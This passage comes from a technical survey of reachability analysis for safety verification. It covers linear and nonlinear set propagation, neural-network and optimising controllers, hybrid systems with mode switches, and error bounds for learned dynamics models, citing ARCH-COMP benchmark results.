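where X₀ is the starting set and W is the set of possible disturbances. Girard, Le Guernic and Maler used this in 2006 for an algorithm that stores three sets: the mapped starting set MᵏX₀, the mapped disturbance MᵏW, and the accumulated sum of all earlier disturbances. At each step the program adds the mapped disturbance to the accumulated sum, then multiplies the first two sets by M. It never multiplies the accumulated sum, so it can enclose each new piece in a box once, and no later step turns or stretches that box.

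In the example, the accumulated disturbance at step 4 fits in a box with half-widths 0.25 and 0.24. Adding the mapped starting square gives a set with four generators and the exact half-widths, 1.63 and 1.62. However, using the box overestimates the largest x + y by 0.07. If the safety test concerns x + y, the program can instead accumulate the support function in that direction, which needs one number and adds no overestimate.

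*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme to take much longer time steps. In continuous time, each set also has to cover the states between two time points, and a longer step normally makes that cover looser. The program starts with a long step and tests the resulting set. If the set touches the unsafe region, the program goes back and halves the step. After several successful steps, it tries doubling the step length. It prepares the matrices and sets for every step length in advance, building them from those for half that length, so that changing the step takes little computation.

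They tested the program on standard engineering models against two fixed-step methods. On the Building model, with 48 variables, it needed 239 steps, compared with 10,000 for the fixed-step methods. On the Heat model, with 200 variables, it needed 28 steps instead of 20,000 and took 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the faster fixed-step method. The program can prove everything that the same calculation would prove using the shortest step throughout. It makes the sets only as tight as the particular safety test requires, so each new test needs a new computation.

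ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, provides broader evidence on linear systems. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a heat-flow problem in several sizes. The tool CORA solved the version with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes, but neither competing tool solved the one with a million. The organisers also generated random problems that the developers had not seen, and these are a better guide to ordinary use. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, while its competitor, JuliaReach, solved none with more than 100.

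Disturbances that change over time still take a long time to analyse. JuliaReach analysed a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables in 4 seconds when the load was unknown but constant, but took 869 seconds when the load could vary within the same range.

### Why nonlinear systems are harder

A nonlinear system bends sets, so no single matrix moves them exactly. The usual remedy is to replace the dynamics near the centre of the set with a linear map and add a bound on the difference, the *linearisation error*. With one variable, this error is at most ½H·r², where r is the half-width and H bounds the second derivative of the dynamics over the set. The error recursion becomes

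r(k+1) ≤ L·r(k) + ½H·r(k)² + ε.

Here L is the slope at the centre. A wider set has a larger linearisation error, which makes the next set wider still. Take L = 0.9, H = 1 and ε = 0.004. A starting half-width of 0.1 shrinks towards 0.055. A starting half-width of 0.2 stays below 0.3 for 12 steps, passes 1 at step 22 and exceeds 800 by step 27, so an engineer can learn little about the cause of the blow-up from the last steps of the proof. The boundary between the two outcomes is a half-width of about 0.145, and if ε were above 0.005, every starting half-width would blow up. Cutting the wider starting interval in half gives two intervals of half-width 0.1. If the same constants hold for each, both settle, which means the original blow-up came from slack in the bound.

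Order reduction makes this feedback worse, because the slack it adds also increases the next linearisation error. To limit this, RAZeR calculates how much extra width boxing and absorption would each add after the next linear map, and uses whichever adds less for each surplus generator. For the three generators boxed in the example, its formula gives 0.117, the widening that appeared at step 4.

Krsmanović and colleagues ran each method from start to finish on eleven nonlinear problems, with order limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20. The numbers of runs that finished without the set exploding were:

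| Method | Runs completed, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| RAZeR | 44 |
| Girard | 43 |
| Combastel | 39 |
| PCA | 18 |
| Scott | 9 |

RAZeR gave tighter bounds on most problems and took about 10% longer on average, but no method was best on every problem. On the JET problem at order 3, Girard's method failed, while Scott's gave a bound nearly six times tighter than RAZeR's.

Two of the problems use the same model of enzyme activity, but one starting set is five times as wide as the other. In a linear system, the final sets would differ by at most that factor. With Girard's method, they differed by a factor of 66 at order 3 and 19 at order 20. Allowing more generators is worth trying before changing the method. On the problem with the wider starting set, raising the order limit from 3 to 20 made RAZeR's final bound 32 times tighter with almost no change in running time.

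*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the competition's nonlinear category, three of six tools proved that an automated car would follow its planned path without a collision. JuliaReach was the fastest, at 32 seconds, compared with 152 for CORA and 573 for DynIbex. But it proved a weaker claim, because it does not support disturbances that vary over time and so treated them as unknown constants.

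Another problem in that category tracks three chemical concentrations that always sum to exactly 1, so any width in the computed range of the sum is overestimation. Four tools that propagate sets took between 25 seconds and almost two hours per case, and all of them returned a range with some width. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, derived the exact sum symbolically in 0.2 seconds.

### Neural-network controllers

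When a neural network controls the system, the proof must also pass each set through the network. This adds slack if the program keeps only the range of possible controls and discards which control goes with which state.

In the scalar example, suppose the controller is u = −0.4x, limited to pushes of 0.3. While the push is below its limit, the next state is 0.8x + w, and the half-width never exceeds 0.5. A program that treats u as an independent interval has to assume that the controller might push the wrong way, so it computes half-widths of 0.1, 0.26, 0.52, 0.93, 1.51 and 2.21. The proof then fails at step 6, whereas it lasted until step 9 with the control switched off.

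Verification tools are designed to preserve the link between the state and the network's output. CORA passes polynomial zonotopes through the network layer by layer. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output between linear functions of the state, then combines these bounds with Taylor models of the machine. Only the gap between the two bounds then acts as a new disturbance.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) shows where the links still fail. It covers four tools, each tried on up to 12 problems, with networks of at most a thousand neurons. For a quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times narrower in each uncertain variable. For a cart balancing a pole, CORA succeeded only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each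 variable. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that passing the set through the network so often adds slack.

No tool verified the full spacecraft-docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set CORA computed exploded in size. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on distance. The rule can't fully explain it, because it plays no part in computing the set.

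The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, the organisers supplied one network trained in the ordinary way and another trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network.

### Controllers that optimise as they run

Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step, often by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a planned sequence of controls to reduce an objective function. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) analyse such a controller in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* by adding its planned controls to the state, so that each adjustment becomes a step of the system.

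The horizon becomes much longer because the proof has to cover the controller's adjustments as well as the motion. The controller for a simulated cart with a pole makes 50 decisions in five seconds, each with eight adjustments, for a total of 400 adjustments. The formulas are also large. The gradient for a single control is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator, and bounding them separately ignores how they depend on each other.

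Le and colleagues use Taylor models with a form of shrink wrapping that treats the planned controls separately from the physical state. They also keep the errors in the predicted states symbolic for longer. Without these techniques, the bounds for the cart diverged when it reversed direction. With them, the computation took 5.4 hours for a starting position known to within a tenth of a millimetre. The computation for a flying robot with a simpler gradient took 1.2 hours. Le and colleagues recommend designing such controllers with the proof in mind, by planning fewer steps ahead, making fewer adjustments and starting each optimisation afresh.

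## Systems that switch modes: splitting sets and the explosion of cases

The methods so far assume that the same equations hold throughout. In many machines the equations change abruptly, for example when a gear engages or a thermostat turns on the heating. A *hybrid system* both evolves smoothly and makes sudden changes. When a computed set reaches such a change, some of its states switch earlier than others, and the program may have to follow several sets instead of one.

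### Hybrid automata

Engineers usually describe such a system as a *hybrid automaton*. It has *modes*, each with its own differential equation, called the *flow*. A *guard* is the set of states in which the system can leave one mode for another, and a *reset* is the rule that gives the state just after the switch. Many versions also give each mode a condition that the state must satisfy while the system is in that mode.

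A bouncing ball needs only one mode. Its state is height and velocity, gravity determines its flow, and its guard is height zero while falling. The reset reverses the velocity and multiplies it by, say, 0.8. A thermostat has two modes, heating on and heating off, and its resets leave the temperature unchanged. In both examples the switch is *urgent*: it happens as soon as the state meets the guard. Other guards only permit a switch, and these can model an operator who may press a button at any time.

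Suppose a room starts somewhere between 20 and 21°C with the heating off and cools by 0.1°C a minute. The heating comes on at 19°C and warms the room by 0.2°C a minute. A room that starts at 20°C reaches 19°C after 10 minutes, and one that starts at 21°C reaches it after 20. At minute 15, the reachable set has a part in each mode, with temperatures from 19 to 19.5°C where the heating is off and from 19 to 20°C where it is on. By minute 20, the heating has come on in every case and the range is 19 to 21°C. This range is twice as wide as at the start, even without any disturbance or slack, because the room warms twice as fast as it cooled and the switching times are spread over 10 minutes.

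### Crossing a guard, step by step

Le Guernic and Girard (2009), in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions*, give a procedure for systems whose flow is linear in each mode:

1. Move the set through the current mode one time step at a time, discarding states that break the mode's condition.
2. Test each step's set against the guard. If the guard is a flat surface c·x = d, the set meets it when d lies between the smallest and largest values of c·x over the set.
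3. Intersect every set that meets the guard with the guard.
4. Enclose all these pieces in one convex set.
5. Apply the reset, which gives a starting set in the new mode.
6. If the program has already explored that mode from a set containing this one, drop it. Otherwise, add it to the list of sets still to process.

The third step is awkward for zonotopes and support functions because neither handles intersections exactly. *Zonotope/Hyperplane Intersection for Hybrid Systems Reachability Analysis* (Girard and Le Guernic, 2008) reduces it to a two-dimensional problem. To find how far the intersection extends in a direction ℓ, the program needs only the values of c·x and ℓ·x, so it projects the set onto a plane and cuts the projection with a line. CORA still used this method for some problems in the 2026 competition. For curved guards, *Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear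 Guard Sets* (Kochdumper and Althoff) gives a tight enclosure that can be computed in polynomial time.

### Keeping the pieces apart or merging them

A program could skip the fourth step and follow every piece separately. If the set splits in two at each crossing, 20 crossings produce 2²⁰ sets, about a million. The number can grow faster in practice, because a set usually takes many time steps to pass through a guard and each step leaves its own piece. With ten pieces per crossing, six crossings produce a million sets. Existing tools enclose the pieces in a single convex shape to avoid this growth, according to *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024).

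Merging keeps the number of sets down but adds slack. If the ball is dropped from rest at a height between 1 and 1.2 metres, it lands after 0.45 to 0.49 seconds and rebounds at 3.5 to 3.9 metres per second. At 0.6 seconds its true height is between 35 and 42 centimetres. A program that has merged all the landings keeps only the range of landing times and the range of rebound speeds. It has to allow for a ball that lands first and rebounds fastest, even though the balls that land first rebound slowest. Its range is 32 to 47 centimetres, more than twice as wide as the true one. Splitting the starting heights at 1.1 metres and following the halves separately gives 34 to 44 centimetres, which removes half of the slack.

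Le Guernic and Girard measured this slack by placing an artificial guard in the path of a five-variable linear system. The equations were the same on both sides and the reset changed nothing, so any extra width came from the way the program handled the crossing. The set widened, especially when it met the guard at a shallow angle. Shorter time steps and more directions reduced the excess but can't remove it, because the program still encloses all the pieces in one convex set. An engineer can run the same test on any tool.

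### A spacecraft that may abort at any time

The ARCH-COMP competition includes a spacecraft that approaches a target from about a kilometre away and changes controllers at 100 metres. It may also abort, after which it drifts without control and must not hit the target during the rest of the 300-minute horizon. Althoff and colleagues report these times for the linear version of the problem in 2026:

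| When the abort can happen | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| At minute 120 | 11 s | 1.2 s |
| Minutes 120 to 125 | 17 s | 1.2 s |
| Minutes 120 to 145 | 27 s | 1.8 s |
| At minute 240 | 39 s | 108 s |
| Minutes 235 to 240 | 67 s | no result |
| Minutes 230 to 240 | 71 s | no result |
| Minutes 50 to 150 | 120 s | no result |
| Minutes 0 to 240 | 239 s | no result |

CORA united all the sets that touched the abort guard before intersecting them with it. Allowing an abort at any time up to minute 240 therefore took six times as long as allowing one only at minute 240, rather than thousands of times as long. JuliaReach was much faster on the early aborts but slower on the abort at minute 240, even though that abort time is exact. A preliminary analysis had put the last safe moment to abort at around minute 250, so a late abort probably leaves little safety margin.

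For the nonlinear version, with an abort between minutes 120 and 150, CORA took 37 seconds, JuliaReach 61 and DynIbex 141. A fourth tool, Ariadne, could not finish because, as Geretti and colleagues explain, the abort guard generated too many trajectories and Ariadne had no way to recombine them, even though the guard has a very simple shape.

Many crossings need not cause trouble if all states cross together. The competition's model of an electric brake switches 1,001 times in a tenth of a second, but its guard depends only on a clock. Using only boxes, JuliaReach verified the brake in 0.1 seconds, or 0.17 seconds when the switching times could vary slightly.

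### Making the merged set tighter

A compromise is to group the pieces into *clusters*, usually of pieces that cross at similar times, and merge each cluster into one set. JuliaReach needed clustering for the abort at minute 240. Using more clusters adds less slack at this crossing but leaves more sets to follow to the next one.

Another option is to enclose the pieces in a shape with more faces. The program chooses a list of directions, called the *template*, and bounds the set in each one. Le Guernic and Girard tried this on an object that steers through a grid of squares, each with its own target velocity. On the harder of two layouts, the computation took 0.9 seconds with boxes and 55 seconds with octagons, but the octagons gave a much smaller reachable set.

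Good directions are hard to guess when there are many variables. Althoff and Krogh (2012), in *Avoiding Geometric Intersection Operations in Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, tested SpaceEx, a general-purpose tool that uses templates, on a car's powertrain with a gap between two gears. With seven variables, SpaceEx needed octagonal directions plus 500 random ones. The computation took almost three hours, even though they had shrunk the starting set to 5% of its original size in each direction.

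Their own method avoids intersections altogether. It takes the last set that lies entirely before the guard and maps each of its states to the point where that state will land. If the state z moved at a constant velocity b towards the guard n·x = d, it would arrive after a time

(d − n·z)/(n·b),

and the landing point would follow directly. Real velocities change along the way, so the program adjusts b to the starting state, bounds the remaining error over all possible arrival times, and adds that bound to the result. All the landing points end up in one set, so there are no pieces to merge.

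The usual geometric method took a total of 13 seconds for the two guards with seven variables and 287 seconds with nine, and it was infeasible with eleven. The mapping took 0.13 seconds with seven variables and 0.15 seconds with nine. The full analysis with 101 variables took 26 minutes. The geometric result was slightly tighter where both methods worked. The mapping also requires every trajectory to hit the guard within a bounded time, so it can't handle a set that only partly crosses.

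### Reducing the number of cases

Splitting the starting set limits the slack from both merging and nonlinear flows, but halving every variable's range in a 20-variable system produces about a million pieces. It is better to split only the variables that most affect when, or whether, the system crosses a guard. In the ball example, that variable is the drop height. The program can also wait until a proof fails and split only the piece for which it failed.

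DynIbex did this on a problem with two coupled oscillators, which has no mode switches but bends sets strongly, and needed 363 runs and 17 minutes. CORA split the starting set into 13 pieces and took about ten minutes. It also needed two artificial guards across the flow, and Geretti and colleagues report that the set would have exploded without them. Such a guard adds slack from merging, as in Le Guernic and Girard's test, but it also flattens the set along its direction of travel, and here the flattening helped more than the slack hurt. JuliaReach solved the problem in 0.4 seconds with Taylor models, so it makes sense to try another set shape before splitting.

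Sometimes the engineer can remove the switching from the model. In another competition problem, three vehicles drive in a platoon and may lose and regain radio contact at any moment, any number of times. CORA and JuliaReach replaced the two modes with a single mode whose coefficients vary over a range covering both, a technique called *continuization*. The new model allows behaviour the real platoon never shows, but it has no guards to cross. CORA verified the looser of two spacing limits in 8 seconds and the tighter one in 25, while JuliaReach took 22 and 180 seconds.

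*Hybrid zonotopes* store many cases in one formula. Some of their coefficients can take only the values −1 and 1, and each of these doubles the number of cases. By a theorem cited in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023), a hybrid zonotope with 20 such coefficients represents a union of about a million constrained zonotopes. The formula stays short because its length grows only in proportion to the number of coefficients, as *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) explains. But checking whether any of the cases is unsafe takes exponential time in the worst case. *pyspect* (2025), a paper on a verification toolbox, also warns that the formula can keep growing over time.

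*Abstraction with refinement*, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues applied to hybrid systems in 2003, starts with a coarse model with a few abstract states, each standing for a region. If no path in this model leads to an unsafe region, the real system is safe. If some paths do, the program runs a precise reachability computation along those paths only. When a path turns out to be impossible, the program splits the regions that allowed it and tries again.

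The exploration can end at the sixth step of the guard-crossing procedure if every new set lies inside one that the program has already explored. Later crossings then cannot reach any new states, so the proof covers all future time. CORA used a similar check in a version of the platoon problem that limits when contact can fail. It enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and confirmed that the system later returned to the enlarged set. The whole proof took 162 seconds to compute and holds for all future time.

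### Undecidability, grazing and Zeno behaviour

The limit on exact reachability applies even to simple hybrid automata. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide reachability for every automaton whose variables are all clocks except one, a stopwatch that some modes can pause. Such an automaton can store numbers in its variables and test them with guards, which is enough to simulate any computer program. Reachability is decidable if all the variables are ordinary clocks.

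Even an over-approximation may be inconclusive, or computing it may never finish. Le Guernic and Girard say that their procedure may not terminate when there is no time limit. Two kinds of behaviour are especially likely to cause this.

*Grazing* means that a trajectory touches a guard almost tangentially, so a tiny change in the starting state decides whether it crosses. In the landing-time formula, n·b is then close to zero and the range of arrival times becomes very large. In a tool's output, grazing usually appears as a long run of time steps that all touch the guard, followed by a sudden widening. The tool may also report crossings that never happen, because the over-approximation touches the guard when the real states do not.

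One ARCH-COMP problem tests this with a predator–prey cycle that passes close to the edge of a circular guard. Some starting states enter and leave the circle once, and others do so twice. The tools had to find both histories and enclose all the final states in a box with an area below 0.01:

| Tool | Time | Area of the final box |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.6 s | 0.00009 |
| CORA | 9.6 s | 0.0089 |
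| DynIbex | 21 s | 0.00065 |
| Ariadne | 81 s | 0.00025 |

All four tools succeeded, though CORA's box was about 100 times larger than JuliaReach's. JuliaReach split the starting set into five intervals in each dimension, while DynIbex did not split it.

*Zeno behaviour* is an infinite number of switches in a finite time. Each flight of the bouncing ball lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. A ball dropped from 1 metre would complete infinitely many bounces within 4.1 seconds, and after the 50th bounce the next comes 13 microseconds later. In the output, the number of crossings keeps rising while simulated time barely advances. Many programs stop after a fixed number of crossings, so a plot that shows no unsafe state does not rule one out at later times.

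The program can solve this by deliberately using a looser set, such as all rebound speeds from 0 to 3.9 metres per second. The next bounce gives speeds from 0 to 3.1, which lie inside that range, so the exploration stops after one more bounce. This loses the timing of each bounce but proves that the ball never again rises above 78 centimetres.

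## Bounding the error of a learned dynamics model over many steps

The methods so far start from equations for the machine. Nobody can write accurate equations for a legged robot on gravel, or for a drone whose propellers stir the air around its frame, so engineers instead train a neural network on recorded motion. Such a network is one kind of *world model*, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. A program can propagate sets through the network as before, but the proof also needs a bound on the network's prediction error, and training does not supply one.

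### Feeding predictions back into the model

Most learned dynamics models predict one step ahead. Training adjusts the network until, given a recorded state and action, its output is close to the recorded next state. To look 20 steps ahead, a program feeds each prediction back into the network with the next action, a procedure called a *rollout*. From the second step onwards, the input is slightly wrong. Later inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's one-step error can be much larger on them.

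In the error recursion r(k+1) ≤ L·r(k) + ε, the factor L accounts for the amplification of earlier errors. The model also takes its own inaccurate predictions as inputs, and the recursion accounts for this only if ε bounds the one-step error everywhere the rollout may reach. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) states this condition as a uniform bound over the rollout region and notes that a model with a low training loss may not satisfy it.

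The recursion has two versions. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, L is the stretching of the learned network, and ε must hold at the states the real machine visits. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, L is the stretching of the real system, and ε must hold at the predicted states. The first version is often more practical because a verification tool can bound a network's stretching from its weights, whereas the real system's L has to come from physics. Combining the network's L with an ε measured along predicted paths does not give a valid bound.

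In the scalar example, suppose the learned model can be wrong by up to 0.05 per step, in addition to gusts of 0.1. Then ε is 0.15, and the half-width is 1.94 at step 7 and 2.47 at step 8, so the provable horizon falls only from 8 steps to 7.

The loss is larger if the error bound covers too small a region. Suppose the engineer has data only for |x| ≤ 1. At step 5 the half-width is 1.12, so some possible states lie where the model's error has no known bound, and the proof stops there. The engineer therefore picks a region, bounds the error in it, computes the reachable set and checks that the set stays inside the region. Validated integration uses the same kind of check for its rough enclosure.

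### A one-step bound from data

The difference between a recorded next state and the predicted one is a *residual*. Residuals show the error only at the data points. To cover the states in between, the engineer needs a limit on how fast the error can change. If no state in the region is further than d from a data point, and the error changes by at most G per unit of distance, then

ε = largest residual + G·d.

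G is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model. In the scalar example with the control off, both constants are about 1.2, so G is at most about 2.4. If the largest residual in still air is 0.02, the engineer can guarantee a model error of at most 0.05 by placing a data point within 0.0125 of every state. This requires 160 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, or about 17 trillion points for six variables with the same spacing.

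Two things can invalidate this bound. First, the real system's Lipschitz constant can't be determined from data, because a sudden change may lie between two measurements. Second, if gusts were blowing during the measurements, each residual includes their effect as well as the model's error. A gust can cancel the error, so the engineer has to add the largest possible gust effect to every residual.

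*Gaussian processes* are a statistical alternative. At each state they give a prediction and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data. Under suitable assumptions, the true dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the prediction at every state at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of failure does not add up over the steps of a rollout. The usual 95% interval is too narrow for this guarantee because it covers only one state at a time. Torsten Koller and colleagues based a safe planning method on these bounds in 2018. The guarantee requires a family of functions that contains the true dynamics and a known limit on the complexity of those dynamics. This limit is as hard to justify as a Lipschitz constant. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) add in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that Gaussian processes have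 not scaled as well as neural networks to many variables and large data sets.

### Test loss, ensembles and conformal calibration

Developers usually report a model's average error on test data. A model that is exact on 9,999 test transitions and off by 1 on the last has an average error of 0.0001, but a worst-case bound ε below 1 would be false. The average also describes only the conditions under which the data were collected. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a model on data from one control policy and kept measuring its error as they improved the policy. The error rose as the new policy diverged from the original, though more slowly when the model had more data.

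An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to disagree where data is scarce, so many planners use disagreement as a warning. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. For example, one widely used navigation dataset contains position labels that don't match the camera images, and every network trained on it is likely to learn that mismatch. Disagreement may still be a useful warning, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the prediction error.

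*Conformal calibration* gives a probabilistic guarantee. The engineer runs the system 99 times, records the largest prediction error in each run, and takes the largest of the 99. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the others, its error stays below that value with a probability of at least 99%. This requires no Lipschitz constant and no assumption about the network. The bound covers the whole run, so it doesn't have to be compounded from step to step. Calibrating each step separately gives a weaker guarantee, since 20 steps at 99% each guarantee only 80% for the whole run.

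The 99% is an average over runs and over possible calibration sets. The method could be wrong every time the drone flies near a wall, as long as such flights are rare. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, and a new planner changes them by choosing different actions. To keep the guarantee, engineers have to recalibrate with runs from the new planner. Even then, a 1% chance of an error of any size remains, so the guarantee can't be used in a worst-case proof.

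### Why planning makes the error worse

A planner compares many possible action sequences and chooses the one with the best predicted result. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, so the planner tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed. The plan that looks best will then turn out, on average, 2.5 standard deviations worse than predicted, or 3.9 if there are 10,000 plans.

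Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on three published world models that predict compact summaries of camera images. In their main test, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws 300 more like them, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

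The effect varied across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss on the wall task from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The bad plans on that task combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

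The model's own output did not reveal the bad plans either. Tian and colleagues tested how well various measures distinguished failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on the wall task, and measures of how unfamiliar the predicted states looked did at most slightly better. *ATLAS* reports a similar weakness on a block-pushing task. Distance from the training data predicted failure with a score of 0.76 when measured inside the network, but only 0.44 when measured in the final representation that the planner uses.

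Tian and colleagues improved the planner by adding a second small network, which estimates the actions that led from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match these estimates. This took little computation and raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

A worst-case bound holds despite this selection effect. If every candidate's predicted outcome is within e of its true outcome, the chosen plan is at most 2e worse than the best candidate, because the prediction may be too favorable by e for the chosen plan and too unfavorable by e for the best one. The planning theorem in *ATLAS* contains this term, plus others for distortion in the representation. A safety proof whose ε covers all states and actions also holds however the planner found its plan. But ε must then be at least as large as the model's worst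 error anywhere in the region, including rare errors that an average hides and a long search can find.

### Whether the error must grow exponentially

Even when L is above 1, the recursion gives only an upper bound on rollout error, though papers on world models often say that the error grows exponentially. Lambert and colleagues tested how actual errors behave by training networks on simulated three-variable linear systems whose stability they could set exactly. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, grew quickly in systems close to instability, and diverged too fast to plot in unstable ones. The system's dynamics affected the error more than the choice of model did.

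For chaotic systems, the error does grow exponentially. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), a paper on networks that simulate physical equations, puts the lower limit on L at e^(λΔt), where λ is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate and Δt is the time step. Training on whole rollouts made the networks more accurate within the training horizon but less accurate over a single step, and it could not remove the exponential growth. A network can have a smaller L only if it models the system incorrectly. For example, a network that always predicts the same state has L = 0 and a very large ε.

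Even then, exponential growth does not last. *Beyond Myopic World Models* compares three models on a simulated walking humanoid. One predicts the distant state directly, and the other two build it up from shorter predictions. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Steps ahead | Direct prediction | Short learned steps (ADM) | Short steps with built-in physics (MoSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
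| 16 | 1.90 | 28.5 | 9.25 |
| 100 | 5.78 | 49.5 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 7.78 | 51.0 | 20.4 |

ADM's error, converted from squares to distances, grew more than eightfold between steps 1 and 16. It grew by only a third from step 16 to step 200, whereas the earlier rate would have multiplied it by hundreds of billions. Limits on a body's joint angles and speeds also limit how far it can be from its predicted pose. The prediction is of little use by the time the error levels off, so the levelling off doesn't help a safety proof.

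The bound is exact when the model errs in the same direction at every step and the system stretches that error by the same factor everywhere. In the scalar example, if the model left out a slight tilt in the ridge, the tilt would push the cart the same way at every step, and the real error would match the formula.

When errors vary in direction, the bound is much too large for a typical run. With L = 1 and independent errors spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the bound after 100 steps is 5, but the standard deviation of the accumulated error is 0.29. The errors of a learned model are not independent, though. A network makes the same error each time it returns to the same state, so its errors can add up in the same direction.

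The bound can also be loose even in the worst case. Consider a vehicle whose state is position and speed, with 20 steps per second. In one step, an error in speed adds a twentieth of itself to the error in position, so L is 1.05 if distance is measured as the larger of the two errors. Over 60 steps, the recursion allows a starting error to grow by a factor of 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19. The true factor is 4, because a constant error in speed adds to the error in position at a steady rate. Bounding the 60-step map as a whole avoids this excess. Measurements of learned models suggest slow growth too. Bhand and Joshi found that in models trained without their consistency term, 95% of pairs moved apart by a factor of at most about 2.5 over 20 steps for a pendulum and 3 for a cart with a pole, or roughly 5% a step.

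Using one ε for the whole region also makes the bound more pessimistic. Suppose the engineer knows the coefficient 1.2 in the scalar example only to within 0.05. The model error is then at most 0.05|x|, which reaches 0.1 at the edge of the safe range. Assuming an error of 0.1 everywhere cuts the provable horizon from 8 steps to 6. Letting the error bound depend on x gives a half-width of 1.98 at step 8, so the provable horizon stays at 8 steps, the same as with a perfect model.

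### Short rollouts and direct prediction

Researchers have tried to avoid compounding errors. In 2014, Erik Talvitie proposed training a model on its own outputs so that it learns to correct them. In 2019, Kavosh Asadi and colleagues proposed a multi-step model.

Janner and colleagues kept the one-step model but shortened the rollouts. Each rollout starts from a real recorded state and runs for a few steps, and the controller trains on many such fragments. They also proved a worst-case bound on how much worse a controller can perform in reality than in the model. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon and can be too loose to be useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step of delay reduces their value by 1%, and the model's probability for any next-step event is within one percentage point of the truth. Even if the controller is the same one that collected the data,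 the bound allows a shortfall of 198, when the highest possible total reward is 100. With worst-case error rates, a related bound for short rollouts is best when the controller does not use the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by substituting measured error rates. Their method matched the best controllers trained without a model while using much less data, but the measured rates are estimates, so they do not guarantee its performance.

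The direct model in *Beyond Myopic World Models* takes the current state and a sequence of actions and predicts the final state in one pass, without predicting the states in between. On the humanoid, its squared error at 200 steps was less than a sixth of ADM's. Much of the gain came from training on long horizons. Retraining ADM on up to 100 steps cut its normalised error at 200 steps from 0.89 to 0.35, close to the direct model's 0.32, but raised its one-step error from 0.14 to 0.34. MoSim, which has built-in physics, did better than the direct model in one case, a running cheetah given random actions, with an error at 200 steps of 0.32 against 0.51. The experiments did not test whether better predictions lead to better control.

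The paper says that direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty, which is especially clear when a guarantee is needed. The error no longer compounds, but the engineer has to bound the error of the long-range prediction. For the humanoid, the input grows from 76 numbers for one step (55 for the state and 21 for the action) to 2,155 for 100 steps, and no data set could cover that space closely. The Lipschitz argument also needs a limit on how much the real system can stretch distances over 100 steps, which may be as large as L¹⁰⁰. The exponential factor then returns in the bound on the error between data points.

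Chunk-wise models predict every state in a short sequence at once. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) pairs one with a controller that also outputs a sequence of actions, but carries out only the first before choosing again. This method had the best average performance of those compared across 19 simulated humanoid tasks, and it also made a real four-legged robot walk on two legs. Performance on a task is weak evidence about prediction error, however, because a controller that observes the real state at every step can correct for a poor model. Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, can also produce a stretch of future states together, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) develops world models of this type.

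### Long videos and real flights

Video world models usually generate each new segment from the ones before, so small flaws accumulate until objects change shape or vanish. *Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to reconstruct the previous segment from the new one, and penalises the generator when the reconstruction fails. The paper reports better quality and consistency in 60-second videos. Its theorem bounds the drift after n segments, but the bound contains a factor Cⁿ, where C describes how well the reverse model keeps different states apart. A better match between the two models reduces ε, the error added at each step, but does not change C. If C is above 1, the useful horizon grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

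The theorem also assumes that different present states have different pasts. A tossed coin can land either way after the same throw, so an accurate reverse model would have to map both results to nearly the same past, and C would be enormous.

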